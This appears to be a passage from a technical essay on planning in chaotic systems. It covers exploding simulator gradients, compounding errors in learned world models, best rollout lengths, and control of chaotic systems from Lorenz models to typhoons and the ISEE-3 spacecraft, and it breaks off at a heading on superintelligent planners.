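When differences double daily, each factor in the derivative is about 2, so the product over 30 days is about 2³⁰, or roughly a billion. This derivative is mathematically correct, but it describes only changes so tiny that the runs with and without them are still close together on day 30. It is useless for any change a planner could make, and even its sign varies almost at random from one rollout to the next.

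Meanwhile the average payoff may change quite smoothly with the plan. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, illustrate this with a curve that combines a broad bowl with a fine ripple:

l(x) = 0.1 sin(wx/π) + (x/10)² + 0.1

Here x is the plan, l is its cost, and w sets how fine the ripple is. At x = 5 the bowl has a slope of 0.1. If w/π is 100, the ripple adds a slope between −10 and 10. A planner who averages slopes measured at random nearby points needs about 20,000 measurements before the bowl's slope amounts to two standard errors. Making the ripple twice as fine raises that to 80,000.

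The planner can avoid this by ignoring slopes and using only scores. This method shifts the plan by a random amount σε, where ε is a draw from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the typical size of the shift. It then scores the shifted plan and averages the quantity

(l(x + σε) − b) × ε/σ

over many draws, with b as the average score. If shifts to the right tend to raise the cost, the average is positive. The height of the ripple adds some noise to this estimate, but its steepness does not matter. With σ at 0.3, the value Metz and colleagues used, about 30 draws give the same precision as 20,000 measured slopes, however fine the ripple.

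Researchers often call the gradient computed by differentiating each rollout "pathwise" and the one estimated from scores alone "black-box". Both methods estimate the slope of the average payoff. For a 30-day rollout with daily doubling and a true slope of about 1, the pathwise method would need roughly 10¹⁸ rollouts, whereas a few hundred might be enough to compare two plans by their scores.

### A cart, an ant and a double pendulum

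Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018), in *PIPPS*, traced this failure to what they called "the curse of chaos". Researchers had first taken it for a minor numerical problem or a sign that the search had got stuck. The main test in *PIPPS* was a standard control problem in which a controller pushes a cart back and forth until the pole hanging from it swings up and balances. The controller had three seconds, or 30 steps, and planned with a model learned from data.

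Parmas and colleagues moved the controller's settings along a straight line and calculated the gradient at each point from 1,000 simulated runs. The pathwise gradient was accurate at one end of the line, but at the other its variance was about 400,000 times larger, so an accurate estimate would have taken some 400 million runs. The average cost still changed smoothly along the whole line, as both black-box gradients and simple comparisons of the cost at well-separated settings showed. Parmas and colleagues call the cause "chaos-like", which is suitably cautious because three-second runs are too short to establish a Lyapunov exponent.

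The black-box gradient's advantage in training depended on the amount of noise. With an objective based on the pole's angle and a standard amount of noise, it produced a working controller in 96% of experiments, compared with 74% for the pathwise gradient. With 16 times the noise variance, the rates fell to 45% and 11%. With almost no noise, the pathwise gradient did better, by 69% to 57%. The black-box method learns from differences between runs, and with so little noise the runs are nearly identical.

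Metz and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Over a few steps, the robot's score changed smoothly as they varied its controller, but over more steps the curve became jagged. Averaging over many random draws made the curve smooth again, but the variance of the pathwise gradient still grew exponentially with rollout length. This growth disappeared when they multiplied the controller's initial settings by 0.01. Whether gradients explode can therefore depend on the controller, even for the same robot.

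They then tried to teach the robot to walk using pathwise gradients through all 400 steps of a rollout. They searched extensively but found no training settings that worked, and limiting the size of each gradient did not help. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that needs only scores, easily beat everything they had tried with pathwise gradients.

In another of their examples, the usefulness of gradients depended on where the simulation started. They packed discs of two sizes into a box and asked how the final energy depends on the diameter of the smaller discs. Earlier work had used gradients successfully on this problem by starting near a stable packing, where a small change leads to the same final arrangement. From random starting positions, a small change leads to a different arrangement, and the gradients were useless even though the average energy was well behaved.

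Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, compared pathwise and black-box gradients on a double pendulum. The pathwise gradient had lower variance for short rollouts, but the black-box gradient had lower variance for long ones. They also proved that if payoffs are bounded, the black-box gradient's variance grows at most linearly with the number of steps, which is much slower than exponential growth.

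The paper's other examples involve collisions, which cause a different problem. Suppose the payoff is 1 if a thrown ball clears a wall and 0 if it does not. A very slightly harder throw almost never changes the outcome, so the derivative of nearly every rollout is exactly zero. The average of these derivatives is also zero, and it looks very reliable because they barely vary, even though harder throws clear the wall more often. In a chaotic system, by contrast, the gradients vary widely between rollouts, which a planner can detect.

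### Perturbed plans, truncated rollouts and shadowing

Simulators that supply exact derivatives are still used to train robots. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo and NVIDIA's Newton among the current ones. Users can deal with exploding gradients in several ways, but each involves a trade-off.

Randomly perturbing the plan and using only scores is the most general remedy. Its weakness is that a score is a single number, while a plan may have thousands of adjustable ones, so the number of rollouts needed rises with the size of the plan. Parmas and colleagues therefore combined the two gradients. If V₀ is the variance of the black-box gradient and V₁ that of the pathwise one, the pathwise gradient gets the weight

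α = V₀/(V₀ + V₁)

and the black-box gradient gets the rest. A pathwise gradient with a quarter of the other's variance gets a weight of 0.8, while one with 400,000 times the variance is practically ignored. Suh and colleagues added a safeguard for collisions, where a pathwise gradient can have a low variance and still be wrong.

In *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026) tested whether that safeguard matters in practice. They confirmed that variance weighting goes wrong in examples built around sudden jumps. But on standard robot tasks it did well without any test for jumps, even after they made the ground contacts 10 times stiffer for Ant and 50 times stiffer for a one-legged hopper. Their best version recalculated the weights at every time step. They concluded that variance is usually the main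 obstacle on these tasks, which supports the earlier emphasis on exploding gradients. However, stiff contacts also raise the variance, so chaos is not the only possible cause.

Another remedy is to truncate the calculation, so that the gradient covers only the next few steps. When Metz and colleagues did this with Ant, the robot learned to walk only with a narrow range of truncation lengths. It learned nothing with longer ones, and with shorter ones it learned to lunge a short way forward and stay on its feet, which scores well over the next few steps but doesn't take it far. If a planner's reward comes in the distant future, truncation would leave out most of that reward unless something else supplies an estimate of it.

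Shadowing methods estimate how a long-run average changes with a parameter. In Lorenz's 1963 equations, raising the heating parameter ρ from 28 to 29 raises the long-run average of z by about 1. A planner who tries to find this slope by differentiating a rollout of 30 time units gets a derivative that has grown by a factor of roughly e²⁷, or 500 billion, because the derivative compares two runs with the same starting state, which are bound to separate. The system with slightly stronger heating generally has another run, from a slightly different start, that stays close to the original throughout. A shadowing method searches for that run and compares its average with the original's.

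Engineers have used this method to study turbulent flow. It requires a system whose statistics do not depend on how it started. It can show how a permanent change, such as stronger heating, affects an average over a very long time, but it can't show what a plan will do by a certain date.

*No-propagate algorithm for linear responses of random chaotic systems* (2023) presents an algorithm that avoids multiplying derivatives along the run. It works for systems with random noise at every step, and the paper demonstrates it on a chaotic neural network. If the real system has no such noise, adding it may distort the answer.

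### How learned simulators compound their errors

All of these remedies assume that the simulator's rules are right. Many current simulators learn their rules from data. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning call these simulators world models. Like learned weather models, they usually feed each prediction back in as the next starting point.

Suppose each step introduces a new error of size ε and multiplies the existing error by g. After k steps the total error is

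eₖ = ε(gᵏ − 1)/(g − 1)

Suppose ε is 1% of the largest error the planner can tolerate. If g is 1.1, the total error is 16% of that limit after 10 steps, reaches the limit after about 25, and is more than 11 times the limit after 50. If old errors neither grow nor shrink, the total takes 100 steps to reach the limit. If they shrink by a tenth at every step, the total never exceeds 10% of the limit, and the rollout can continue indefinitely. Errors can therefore accumulate without chaos, but chaos makes them accumulate much faster.

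In practice ε also rises during a rollout, because accumulated errors lead to states unlike any in the training data, where the model is less accurate. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the remedies and finds that several help but "none eliminates the problem".

*SkyJEPA* (2026), which describes a world model for flying drones, measures how much of the model's error comes from feeding its predictions back in. The paper's compounding ratio divides the error of an ordinary rollout by the error when the model receives the true state at every step, so a ratio above 1 means that the feedback increases the error. The ratio stayed lower for a model that predicts a compressed description of the drone's state than for the baseline.

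A world model can avoid feeding its predictions back into itself by predicting a later state directly or generating the whole sequence at once. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested this with models that describe situations in words. A made-up fact inserted into the description persisted in step-by-step rollouts, but its effect faded in models that reasoned directly towards the later state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something similar for control tasks. Policies trained with one-step models got clearly worse as the rollouts lengthened from one step to five, and a model that generated entire sequences had smaller compounding errors. These methods reduce the errors from recursion, but if the system is chaotic, no prediction method can recover details that the starting data do not determine.

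### Short rollouts from real states

Optimisation makes model error more dangerous. A planner that tests many plans tends to pick those whose simulated scores are too high, a problem known as model exploitation. In a long rollout, a plan has more chances to reach states where the simulator's errors raise its score.

Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO) limits the problem by keeping rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for training policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. The algorithm collects real experience, trains a world model on it, and trains the policy mostly on many short simulated rollouts that start from states in that experience. A separate network learns to estimate the total future reward from each state, so a few simulated steps can still influence behaviour in a task that lasts 1,000 steps.

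They derived a guarantee that shows what the rollout length k does. With two of its terms combined, it reads

real return ≥ simulated return − 2r [pγᵏ/(1 − γ)² + km/(1 − γ)]

Here r is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The variable p measures how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data, and m is the model's error per step under the new policy. Longer rollouts shrink the first term in the brackets because the score then depends more on the new policy and less on the old one. They also enlarge the second term because the model has more steps in which to make errors.

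With γ at 0.99, the total penalty is smallest at about 70 steps if m is half of p, and at about 11 steps if m is nine tenths of p. If m equals p, the best length is zero, which means not using the model at all. These lengths come from a worst-case guarantee, so they are not recommended settings, but they show how quickly the useful length shrinks as the model gets worse.

On Ant, MBPO took 300,000 real steps to match the performance that a leading method without a world model reached after 3 million. For the one-legged hopper, rollouts that gradually lengthened from one step to 15 worked best, though fixing the length at one step kept much of the benefit. The model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. With short rollouts, Janner and colleagues found little sign of model exploitation, since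 the trained hopper's simulated and real returns were highly correlated.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents MBPO as a practical approach, with 5 to 20 times as much simulated data as real data in a typical update. But MBPO starts its simulated rollouts from real states observed at all stages of the task, and someone planning a twenty-year school reform has no observed states from the reform's tenth year.

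### The best planning horizon for an imperfect model

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when a planner has to estimate its model from limited data, a longer planning horizon is not always better, even with unlimited computing time.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten states and two possible actions. A reward t steps ahead counted γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, which gives an effective horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The true γ was 0.99, so the effective horizon was about 100 steps. The planner received between 5 and 50 records of ten random steps each, estimated the rules from them, and found the best policy for those estimated rules using a γ that could differ from the true one. They then scored that policy under the true rules with the true γ.

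The best discount factor γ for planning averaged at most about 0.65, equivalent to a horizon of less than three steps. It rose as the planner got more data, and would reach 0.99 with unlimited data.

The reason is overfitting, the same problem that makes a statistical model with too many variables predict badly. If γ is zero, only immediate rewards count, and the best policy is the same whatever the rules for moving between states are. As γ approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies can be best under some set of rules. With so many candidates, one of them is likely to look good only because of accidents in the data. Jiang and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the loss from planning with the estimated model is at most

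R[1/(1 − γ_true) − 1/(1 − γ)] + [2R/(1 − γ)²] √(ln(2SAP/δ)/(2n))

where R is the largest reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, P is the number of policies that could be best at the chosen γ, and n is how often the planner has seen the result of each action in each state. The first part is the cost of being short-sighted, and it falls to zero as γ approaches its true value. The second part is the cost of trusting a poor model. Lengthening the horizon tenfold multiplies it by at least 100, and since it shrinks only with the square root of n, the planner would need at least 10,000 times as much data to bring it back down. Like MBPO's guarantee, this is a worst case, and the real cost is usually smaller.

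A planner with a perfect simulator can have the same problem if it runs too few rollouts. Jiang and colleagues also tested a planning program on RockSample, a game in which a robot explores a map and decides which rocks to collect. The program had an accurate simulator, but it did best when it looked only part of the way ahead. The best depth increased as the number of rollouts per decision rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. In a chaotic system, where chance strongly affects each rollout, a planner can face this limit on depth even when its simulator's rules are completely correct.

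A very short horizon does little harm in these random problems because every step brings a reward and the effect of an action soon fades. It would be disastrous for a plan whose entire reward comes at the end. A planner with a three-year horizon would always reject a school reform that costs money now and brings its benefits in year 20, however good the reform was. Distant benefits still matter, even when model error makes them hard to score.

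A planner can also vary how far ahead it simulates. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets the horizon separately for each state, according to how much error the model accumulates around it. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) ends each rollout when it leaves the region where the model is accurate enough. Both methods fit weather forecasters' finding that some starting states are much easier to predict from than others.

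### Rollout lengths in 2026

Several recent studies have measured which rollout length works best. In *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a simulated car learned to drive with rollouts of different lengths, and its average return peaked at five steps. Longer rollouts made the system overestimate how well its policies would do.

*HaM-World* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a controller planned on four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard setting of six, and planning took three to five times as long. Two well-known systems also use short horizons: TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead in its official configuration, and DreamerV3 trains on simulated trajectories of 15 steps. Controllers like these can work with short horizons because they observe the real state again and replan at every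 step.

Longer rollouts have started to improve results in robot manipulation. *DRILL* (2026) compares three ways of training with world models on LIBERO-Long, a set of long robot tasks. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Rollout length (steps) | WMPO | DRILL-VWI | DRILL-IMG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67.4 | 72.6 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 64.2 | 76.1 | 81.3 |
| 100 | 58.0 | 75.9 | 83.4 |
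| 200 | 49.8 | 70.5 | 78.6 |

WMPO, the older method, did best with the shortest rollouts, while DRILL-IMG did best at 100 steps. WMPO's world model predicted the pixels of the robot's camera images more accurately, but DRILL-IMG's was better at predicting progress on the task, which seems to have kept its longer rollouts useful. A simulator can get much of an image wrong and still rank plans well if its errors have little to do with the score.

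*Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) also found that longer rollouts gave better policies, at least within the range it tested. The researchers replayed recorded actions through their model and a rival model for 100 steps. The rival model's predictions began to drift noticeably at step 50 in several cases and were badly corrupted by step 100 in all three long tasks.

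Some planners simulate fewer steps than their models allow. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compared a world model's error with that of a baseline that assumes nothing moves. The model's error rose gradually, from 7% of the baseline's after 5 steps of the task to 15% after 50 and 19% after 75. Yet the planner simulated only 25 steps when pursuing goals 100 steps away. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that lengthening the rollout to match the distance to the goal let the model reliably identify an expert's actions at least 20 steps ahead. One model still did so at 30 steps, despite its compounding errors.

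Researchers usually check a world model by measuring its error one step ahead, which can be misleading. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model on a navigation task, and the version with the smallest one-step error was the worst at reaching distant goals. Three versions are too few to explain why, and they also differed in how much of the past they used. But the result is a reason not to judge a simulator by its short-range accuracy alone. Learned weather models had a similar problem, in that their good ten-day record hid the missing error growth.

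The step counts in these studies are not directly comparable, because a step can be one robot movement or a block of five. They are also not intrinsic horizons, since a better model or training method can raise the best rollout length from 20 steps to 100. The researchers found the best lengths by training policies with several different lengths and testing which policies succeeded at the task itself. A planner who gets real results only once, after twenty years, can't use this method to find out how long a rollout to trust.

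## Controlling chaotic systems without a long forecast

Engineers control chaotic systems with short forecasts and frequent corrections, much as a person balances a broom on one hand. The person can't predict which way the broom will lean a minute from now, but can keep it upright for far longer than that by watching it and moving the hand.

A single push to the system in Lorenz's 1963 equations doesn't change its long-run averages, but repeated pushes that depend on the system's current state change its rules of motion, and so can change the averages. These pushes can be small because of sensitive dependence. If small differences double every day, a push grows about a thousandfold in ten days, so a controller can produce a desired change by then with a push about a thousandth its size, but it is hard to know which push to make.

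### Waiting for the right moment

In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) introduced a general method, now called OGY after their initials. It relies on the fact that the irregular motion of a chaotic system contains infinitely many regular cycles, all unstable. The system passes near each cycle from time to time, follows it briefly and then moves away.

The controller first records one measurable quantity until near-repetitions reveal some of these cycles, then picks the cycle that gives the best performance. The same record shows how fast the system leaves that cycle. The controller also slightly changes a setting, such as a voltage, to measure how far the cycle moves in response. It then waits until the system happens to pass close to the chosen cycle, and changes the setting just enough for the next pass to land on a path that leads back to the cycle. It makes a new correction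 at every later pass. The method doesn't need the system's equations, and it never forecasts beyond the next pass.

A one-line model of an insect population shows the arithmetic:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

Here x is the population in year n as a fraction of the largest possible one, and r is the growth rate. At r = 4 the model is chaotic. A population of exactly 0.75 would stay there forever, but any small deviation doubles every year. Near that value, raising r by an amount δ raises next year's population by about 0.1875δ. To cancel a deviation d, the controller therefore needs 0.1875δ = 2d, or δ ≈ 10.7d. A population of 0.753, if left alone, will be 0.744 next year. Raising r to 4.032, a change of less than 1%, brings it to 0.7499 instead.

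A controller limited to smaller pushes has to wait longer. If r can change by at most 1%, the controller has to wait until the population comes within 0.00375 of the target, which takes about 360 years on average from a random start. With a limit of 0.1%, the average wait is about 3,600 years. Ott and colleagues tested their method on a two-variable system, where the average wait grew even faster as the permitted push shrank. They also found that random noise occasionally throws the system off its cycle, and the controller then has to wait again. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) reports that methods that steer the system towards the target can cut the wait by orders of magnitude.

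Physicists tested OGY in the laboratory within months. They used a magnetoelastic ribbon, a thin metal strip whose stiffness changes with the magnetic field around it. The ribbon buckled and swayed chaotically in an oscillating field. The experimenters used no equations for the ribbon. By slightly adjusting a single setting, they made its motion repeat every cycle of the field or every two cycles, and switched between the two at will.

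A ribbon that was not chaotic would have been harder to redirect. Boccaletti and colleagues point out that the pushes in such a system generally have to be about as large as the motion itself. By 2000 experimenters had also controlled chaotic lasers, electronic circuits, a chemical reaction and a loop of convecting fluid, mostly compact systems with few important variables. The weather is a pattern spread out in space, and Boccaletti and colleagues considered the control of such patterns an open question.

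### A spacecraft sent to a comet

NASA launched ISEE-3 in August 1978 to study the solar wind. The spacecraft circled L1, a point about 1.5 million km from the Earth in the direction of the Sun, where it could keep pace with the Earth. Orbits around L1 are unstable, and small deviations double roughly every 16 days. Engineers kept ISEE-3 in this orbit for four years with 15 engine firings. eoPortal's *ISEE-3 / ICE* reports that the firings were about 82 days apart and changed the spacecraft's velocity by an average of 2 metres per second each.

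Because of the same instability, ISEE-3 needed little fuel to leave its orbit. In June 1982 it had enough fuel to change its speed by about 310 metres per second. Engineers moved it out of its orbit and through the Earth's magnetic tail, and then past the Moon five times. The last flyby, about 120 km above the surface, sent it away from the Earth and the Moon. On 11 September 1985 it passed 7,862 km from the nucleus of comet Giacobini–Zinner and became the first spacecraft to visit a comet, according to NASA's *ISEE-3/ICE*. In 2008 it still had enough fuel for 150 metres per second, so its manoeuvres since June 1982 had used about 160 metres per second, half a percent of the speed at which the Earth travels around the Sun.

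The spacecraft's path was changed mostly by the Moon's gravity, and the engine mainly set its approach to the Moon. Changing the spacecraft's velocity by one centimetre per second a month before a flyby moves the point of arrival by about 26 km. When the flyby is at a height of 120 km, that shift changes the outgoing path considerably.

*Using Chaos to Guide a Spacecraft to the moon* (2000) cites the mission as a use of sensitive dependence. The mission is good evidence that small pushes can steer a chaotic system, but weaker evidence that a controller can do without long forecasts, because the engineers aimed at a comet three years ahead. They could do this because they knew the laws of gravity almost perfectly and little else disturbed the spacecraft. Even so, the transfer from L1 took 15 thruster firings. eoPortal describes only four as planned, so the rest were presumably corrections.

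### Steering Lorenz's equations

Weather researchers use simulations to study whether small pushes could control the atmosphere. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to keep the fluid in Lorenz's 1963 equations rolling in one direction. One run of the equations stood in for nature. The controller received only noisy measurements of that run, with a typical error of 1.4 in each variable.

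Each round of control began with new measurements and lasted eight time steps, about a tenth of a swing of the fluid. The controller combined the measurements with its previous forecast, which reduced the typical error to 0.32, and ran an ensemble of three forecasts from the result. If at least one forecast showed the fluid reversing, the controller pushed the "natural" run at each of the next seven steps, using the difference between a forecast that reversed and one that did not to set the direction. Otherwise it did nothing.

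Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials for each setting. Each trial lasted about 107 swings and counted as a success only if the fluid never reversed. The table shows results for forecasts four swings long, with pushes to all three variables.

| Size of each push | Push as a share of the system's own movement per step | Successful trials out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 2 |
| 0.03 | 5% | 39 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 39 |
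| 0.1 | 19% | 33 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 124% | 21 |

Miyoshi and Sun stress that control can work with pushes below 3% of the measurement error. However, a push of 9% of the system's own movement, applied at seven steps out of eight, is a substantial force while it lasts. It is still small compared with the reversal it prevents, which would carry the fluid right across its range of states.

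Larger pushes did worse. They did harm when they followed a false alarm or came too early to prevent a reversal, whereas small unnecessary pushes made little difference. Random pushes were ineffective at any size. Forecasts shorter than two and a half swings rarely worked, probably because a reversal takes about 2.3 swings to develop and the controller detected it too late. A forecast of four swings is close to the longest the controller could have used, because at the average growth rate an error of 0.32 reaches about 5 by then.

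*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used the same approach to prevent extreme values in a model with a ring of connected sites. The method was designed to push every site. Mitsui (2025) reported that its success rate fell to about 60% in at least one setting when it could push only one. Mitsui's alternative, which simulates several candidate pushes and chooses the best, succeeded 99.4% of the time.

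### From toy models to typhoons

In August 2014, torrential rain caused landslides in Hiroshima that killed 77 people. Maejima and Miyoshi, in *A Control Simulation Experiment for August 2014 Severe Rainfall Event*, simulated the storm on a 1 km grid and perturbed it for one hour. The perturbations changed the wind by no more than 0.1 metres per second, and they reduced the peak six-hour rainfall from 210 mm to 118 mm. But they altered every variable at every grid point and time step, which Maejima and Miyoshi call "beyond human's engineering capability".

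Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, restricted the controller much more. It could only remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the centre of an idealised tropical cyclone. Every hour for three days, it ran an ensemble of 100 one-hour forecasts and calculated which small removals would bring the storm's central pressure closest to a target value for a weaker storm. Removing vapour was most effective about 250 km from the centre, upstream of the strongest thunderstorms.

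Sawada and colleagues tried six settings, each limiting the removals to a smaller area than the last, and the storm weakened in all but the most restrictive. Its central pressure rose by about 3 hectopascals and its winds slowed by about 5 metres per second (University of Tokyo, 2026). At any one time the controller might need to treat less than 1,000 km², compared with around 100,000 km² in an earlier proposal to cool the sea. It would still have to cut evaporation there by a quarter to a half, and move the operation as the storm changed. The researchers did not measure a success rate, which would require many repeated trials.

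Their study does avoid a common mistake in earlier research, which often ran a simulated storm with and without an intervention and took the difference as the effect, even when the runs extended past the predictability horizon. Someone deciding whether to intervene could not have known which intervention would produce that difference. In a control simulation experiment, the controller has to act on imperfect measurements and forecasts, as it would in reality. But the simulated nature and the controller's forecasts usually follow the same equations, as they did in the cyclone study, so the results don't account for model error.

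Learned models could speed up the search for pushes because they supply gradients. In *Control simulation experiments using a differentiable global climate model*, Nakano, Nasuno and Kodama (2026) used NeuralGCM to find temperature changes that moved a forecast of Typhoon Jebi towards a chosen pressure pattern. This shows that the search works inside the model, but NeuralGCM lacks the rapid early growth of small errors, so its estimate of what a small push would do to a real typhoon is doubtful.

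Nobody has reliably weakened a real storm. In September 1961 an aircraft carried eight canisters of silver iodide into the wall of cloud around the eye of Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft then measured weaker winds nearby. The silver iodide may not have been the cause, because hurricanes also weaken naturally and nobody could rerun Esther without it. The United States pursued the idea in Project Stormfury from 1962 to 1981 without confirming a robust effect.

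A Japanese research programme is looking for ways to make heavy rain less intense by 2050, according to *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026). Finding the pushes is one obstacle. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) calls optimising their time, place and size in a full model of the atmosphere "computationally not practical", though ensemble methods like Sawada's avoid part of that search. Delivering the pushes is probably harder. Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues described influence over extreme weather as "far from operational practice" in *Ensemble Kalman-guided model predictive path integral control for spatially localized suppression* (September 2026).

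### Replanning

The controllers in these simulations repeatedly make a short forecast, act and observe the result, a method called model predictive control. In a typical version that Kuroki and colleagues describe, the controller plans a sequence of actions over a short horizon but carries out only the first. It then moves the horizon forward by one step and plans a new sequence from the newly observed state.

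The benefit is easy to calculate for a system with one variable. Let x be the distance from where the controller wants the system to be. It doubles every day, and each day the system also receives a random kick k of at most 1 unit. The controller measures x each morning with an error m of at most 0.5 and applies a push u:

xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ + uₙ + kₙ₊₁, with uₙ = −2(xₙ + mₙ)

Substituting the push into the first equation gives xₙ₊₁ = kₙ₊₁ − 2mₙ. The new distance doesn't depend on the old one, so x never exceeds 2 units after the first correction, even though a ten-day forecast of the uncontrolled system could be wrong by more than 1,000 units.

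A controller who observes and acts less often loses this advantage quickly.

| Time between corrections | Largest distance from the target | Largest push needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2 | 5 |
| 3 days | 11 | 23 |
| 10 days | 1,535 | 3,071 |

Delay has a similar effect. If each measurement takes a day to reach the controller, the largest distance rises from 2 to 5, even with daily corrections. A controller that observes the system quickly can therefore use less force, up to a point, but one with slow observations and little force cannot keep the system near its target.

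Replanning also works with a somewhat inaccurate model. Suppose x really grows by a factor of 2.5 a day, but the controller's model still uses 2. A ten-day forecast would be off by a factor of about nine, but daily corrections keep x within 4 units. If the true factor is 3 or more, the same rule no longer keeps x within any fixed limit.

### How much information a controller needs

Control theorists proved in the early 2000s that there is a minimum rate at which a controller must receive information to stabilise an unstable system. This is the data-rate theorem. If errors in direction i grow by a factor gᵢ at each step, the controller needs more than

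R = the sum of log₂ gᵢ over all directions in which errors grow

bits of fresh information per step, on average. The pinball described earlier, whose errors grow at least fivefold per bounce, gives a simple case. Suppose that a controller could nudge the ball between bounces and knew its path to within 1 mm. After the next bounce the uncertainty would be 5 mm. A message of two bits can distinguish four possibilities, so at best it narrows the 5 mm to 1.25 mm, slightly worse than before. A message of three bits distinguishes eight, and narrows it to about 0.6 mm. The break-even point is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits per bounce.

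For a launch accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, two bits per bounce would extend the forecast from about three bounces to about 24, and three bits would extend it indefinitely, as long as the controller could push hard enough and random disturbances stayed small. Alternating two-bit and three-bit messages would also be enough, since they average 2.5 bits per bounce. For Lorenz's 1963 equations, the minimum is about one bit per swing.

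Under the theorem, the controller needs a minimum amount of information at each step rather than a long forecast. A modest camera supplies far more than the required 2.3 bits per bounce. But the information must concern the directions in which errors are growing, and it must arrive before the next step. In the atmosphere, errors grow in a great many directions, and they grow fastest in the smallest eddies. Meeting the minimum rate also does not guarantee control, because the theorem assumes that the controller can apply whatever push is needed.

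### When short forecasts are worth more

Planners who can adjust as they go may have little use for long forecasts. In *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It*, the economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen (2021) studied a planner who keeps adapting to a changing environment and pays a cost for each adjustment. They found that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability, even if adjusting is expensive, the distant future is very uncertain and the planner cares a great deal about it.

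A simple model of the same kind shows why. A city wants the number of school places, x, to match the number of pupils, θ, but it is expensive to open and close classrooms. Each year it pays

(xₜ − θₜ)² + c(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)²

where c is the cost of changing the number of places relative to the cost of having the wrong number. If c is 2 and the city values all years equally, its best policy is to close half the gap each year between its present places and a weighted average of expected pupil numbers. This year's number gets half the weight, next year's a quarter, and the number ten years ahead about one two-thousandth. A bad ten-year forecast does little damage, since the city will have corrected its course many times before then.

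If adjustment is fifty times as expensive, with c at 100, the city closes only about a tenth of the gap each year, and the forecast for year ten gets 37% as much weight as this year's number. The weights approach equality as the cost of adjustment rises further, so a city that can choose the size of a school only once needs a long forecast as much as a short one.

### Looking for conditions that break a plan

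Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a method called robust decision making for problems in which experts cannot agree on a forecast or even on the probabilities. Analysts still simulate the long run, but they do so to find out which assumptions a plan depends on.

Suppose a water company is considering a new reservoir. Its analysts choose 1,000 combinations of assumptions about rainfall, demand and building costs, and simulate the plan many times under each. The plan fails in 140. The analysts search for a short description of these failures and find that in 120 of the 140, the rivers carry at least 15% less water than today and demand grows by more than 1% a year.

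The company now has to judge whether those two conditions could plausibly occur together, and how early it would notice them, instead of forecasting how much rain will fall in 2050. It might build a smaller reservoir now, buy the land for an extension, and commit to building the extension if river flow stays below a set level for several years. The analysts then test the revised plan against the same combinations and look for the conditions in which it fails. A US government study of the Colorado River, published in 2012, used this approach to identify the combinations of low flow and drought that would leave the river's users short of water.

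Using a simulator this way is less demanding than forecasting, because it only has to compute what would follow if the assumptions were true, though the result can still be wrong. The analysts will also miss any failure whose cause they left out of the model, and running 1,000 combinations can make the search seem more thorough than it was.

### Irreversible choices, opponents and simulated scores

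Frequent correction helps little when the important action happens only once. A government can adjust interest rates every few weeks, but it cannot undo a war or bring back an extinct species. Some other decisions can be reversed in principle, but planners get no useful feedback in time. Test scores in the second year of a school reform may be a poor predictor of pupils' earnings twenty years later, and a planner who uses those scores to correct the reform may steer it towards the wrong result.

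Opponents make control harder because they can use the system's sensitivity too. In the one-variable example, daily correction keeps x within 2 units even if an opponent chooses every kick, as long as no kick exceeds 1 unit. If kicks can be as large as 10 units, x can reach 11 and the controller may need pushes of 23. Real opponents can also hide the state of the system, or learn the controller's rule and exploit it. For example, if a firm always matches its rival's price cuts, the rival can force the firm's prices down.

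A planner can use many rollouts to score a rule for replanning, just as it can to score a fixed plan. In the water company's simulations, a simulated manager could receive imperfect measurements every month, make a short forecast and adjust the flow from the reservoir. The manager would never need a forecast longer than a few months, but the company would depend on the simulator to get the statistics of droughts, demand and repairs right over thirty years.

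A rule can therefore work even when its score is wrong. In the one-variable example, a simulation that assumes daily doubling would show the rule keeping x within 2 units. If the true factor is 2.5, the real limit is 4, and a planner who relied on the simulation to build a flood wall 3 units high might see it overtopped, even though the controller worked correctly every day.

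## Whether chaos limits what a superintelligent planner can do

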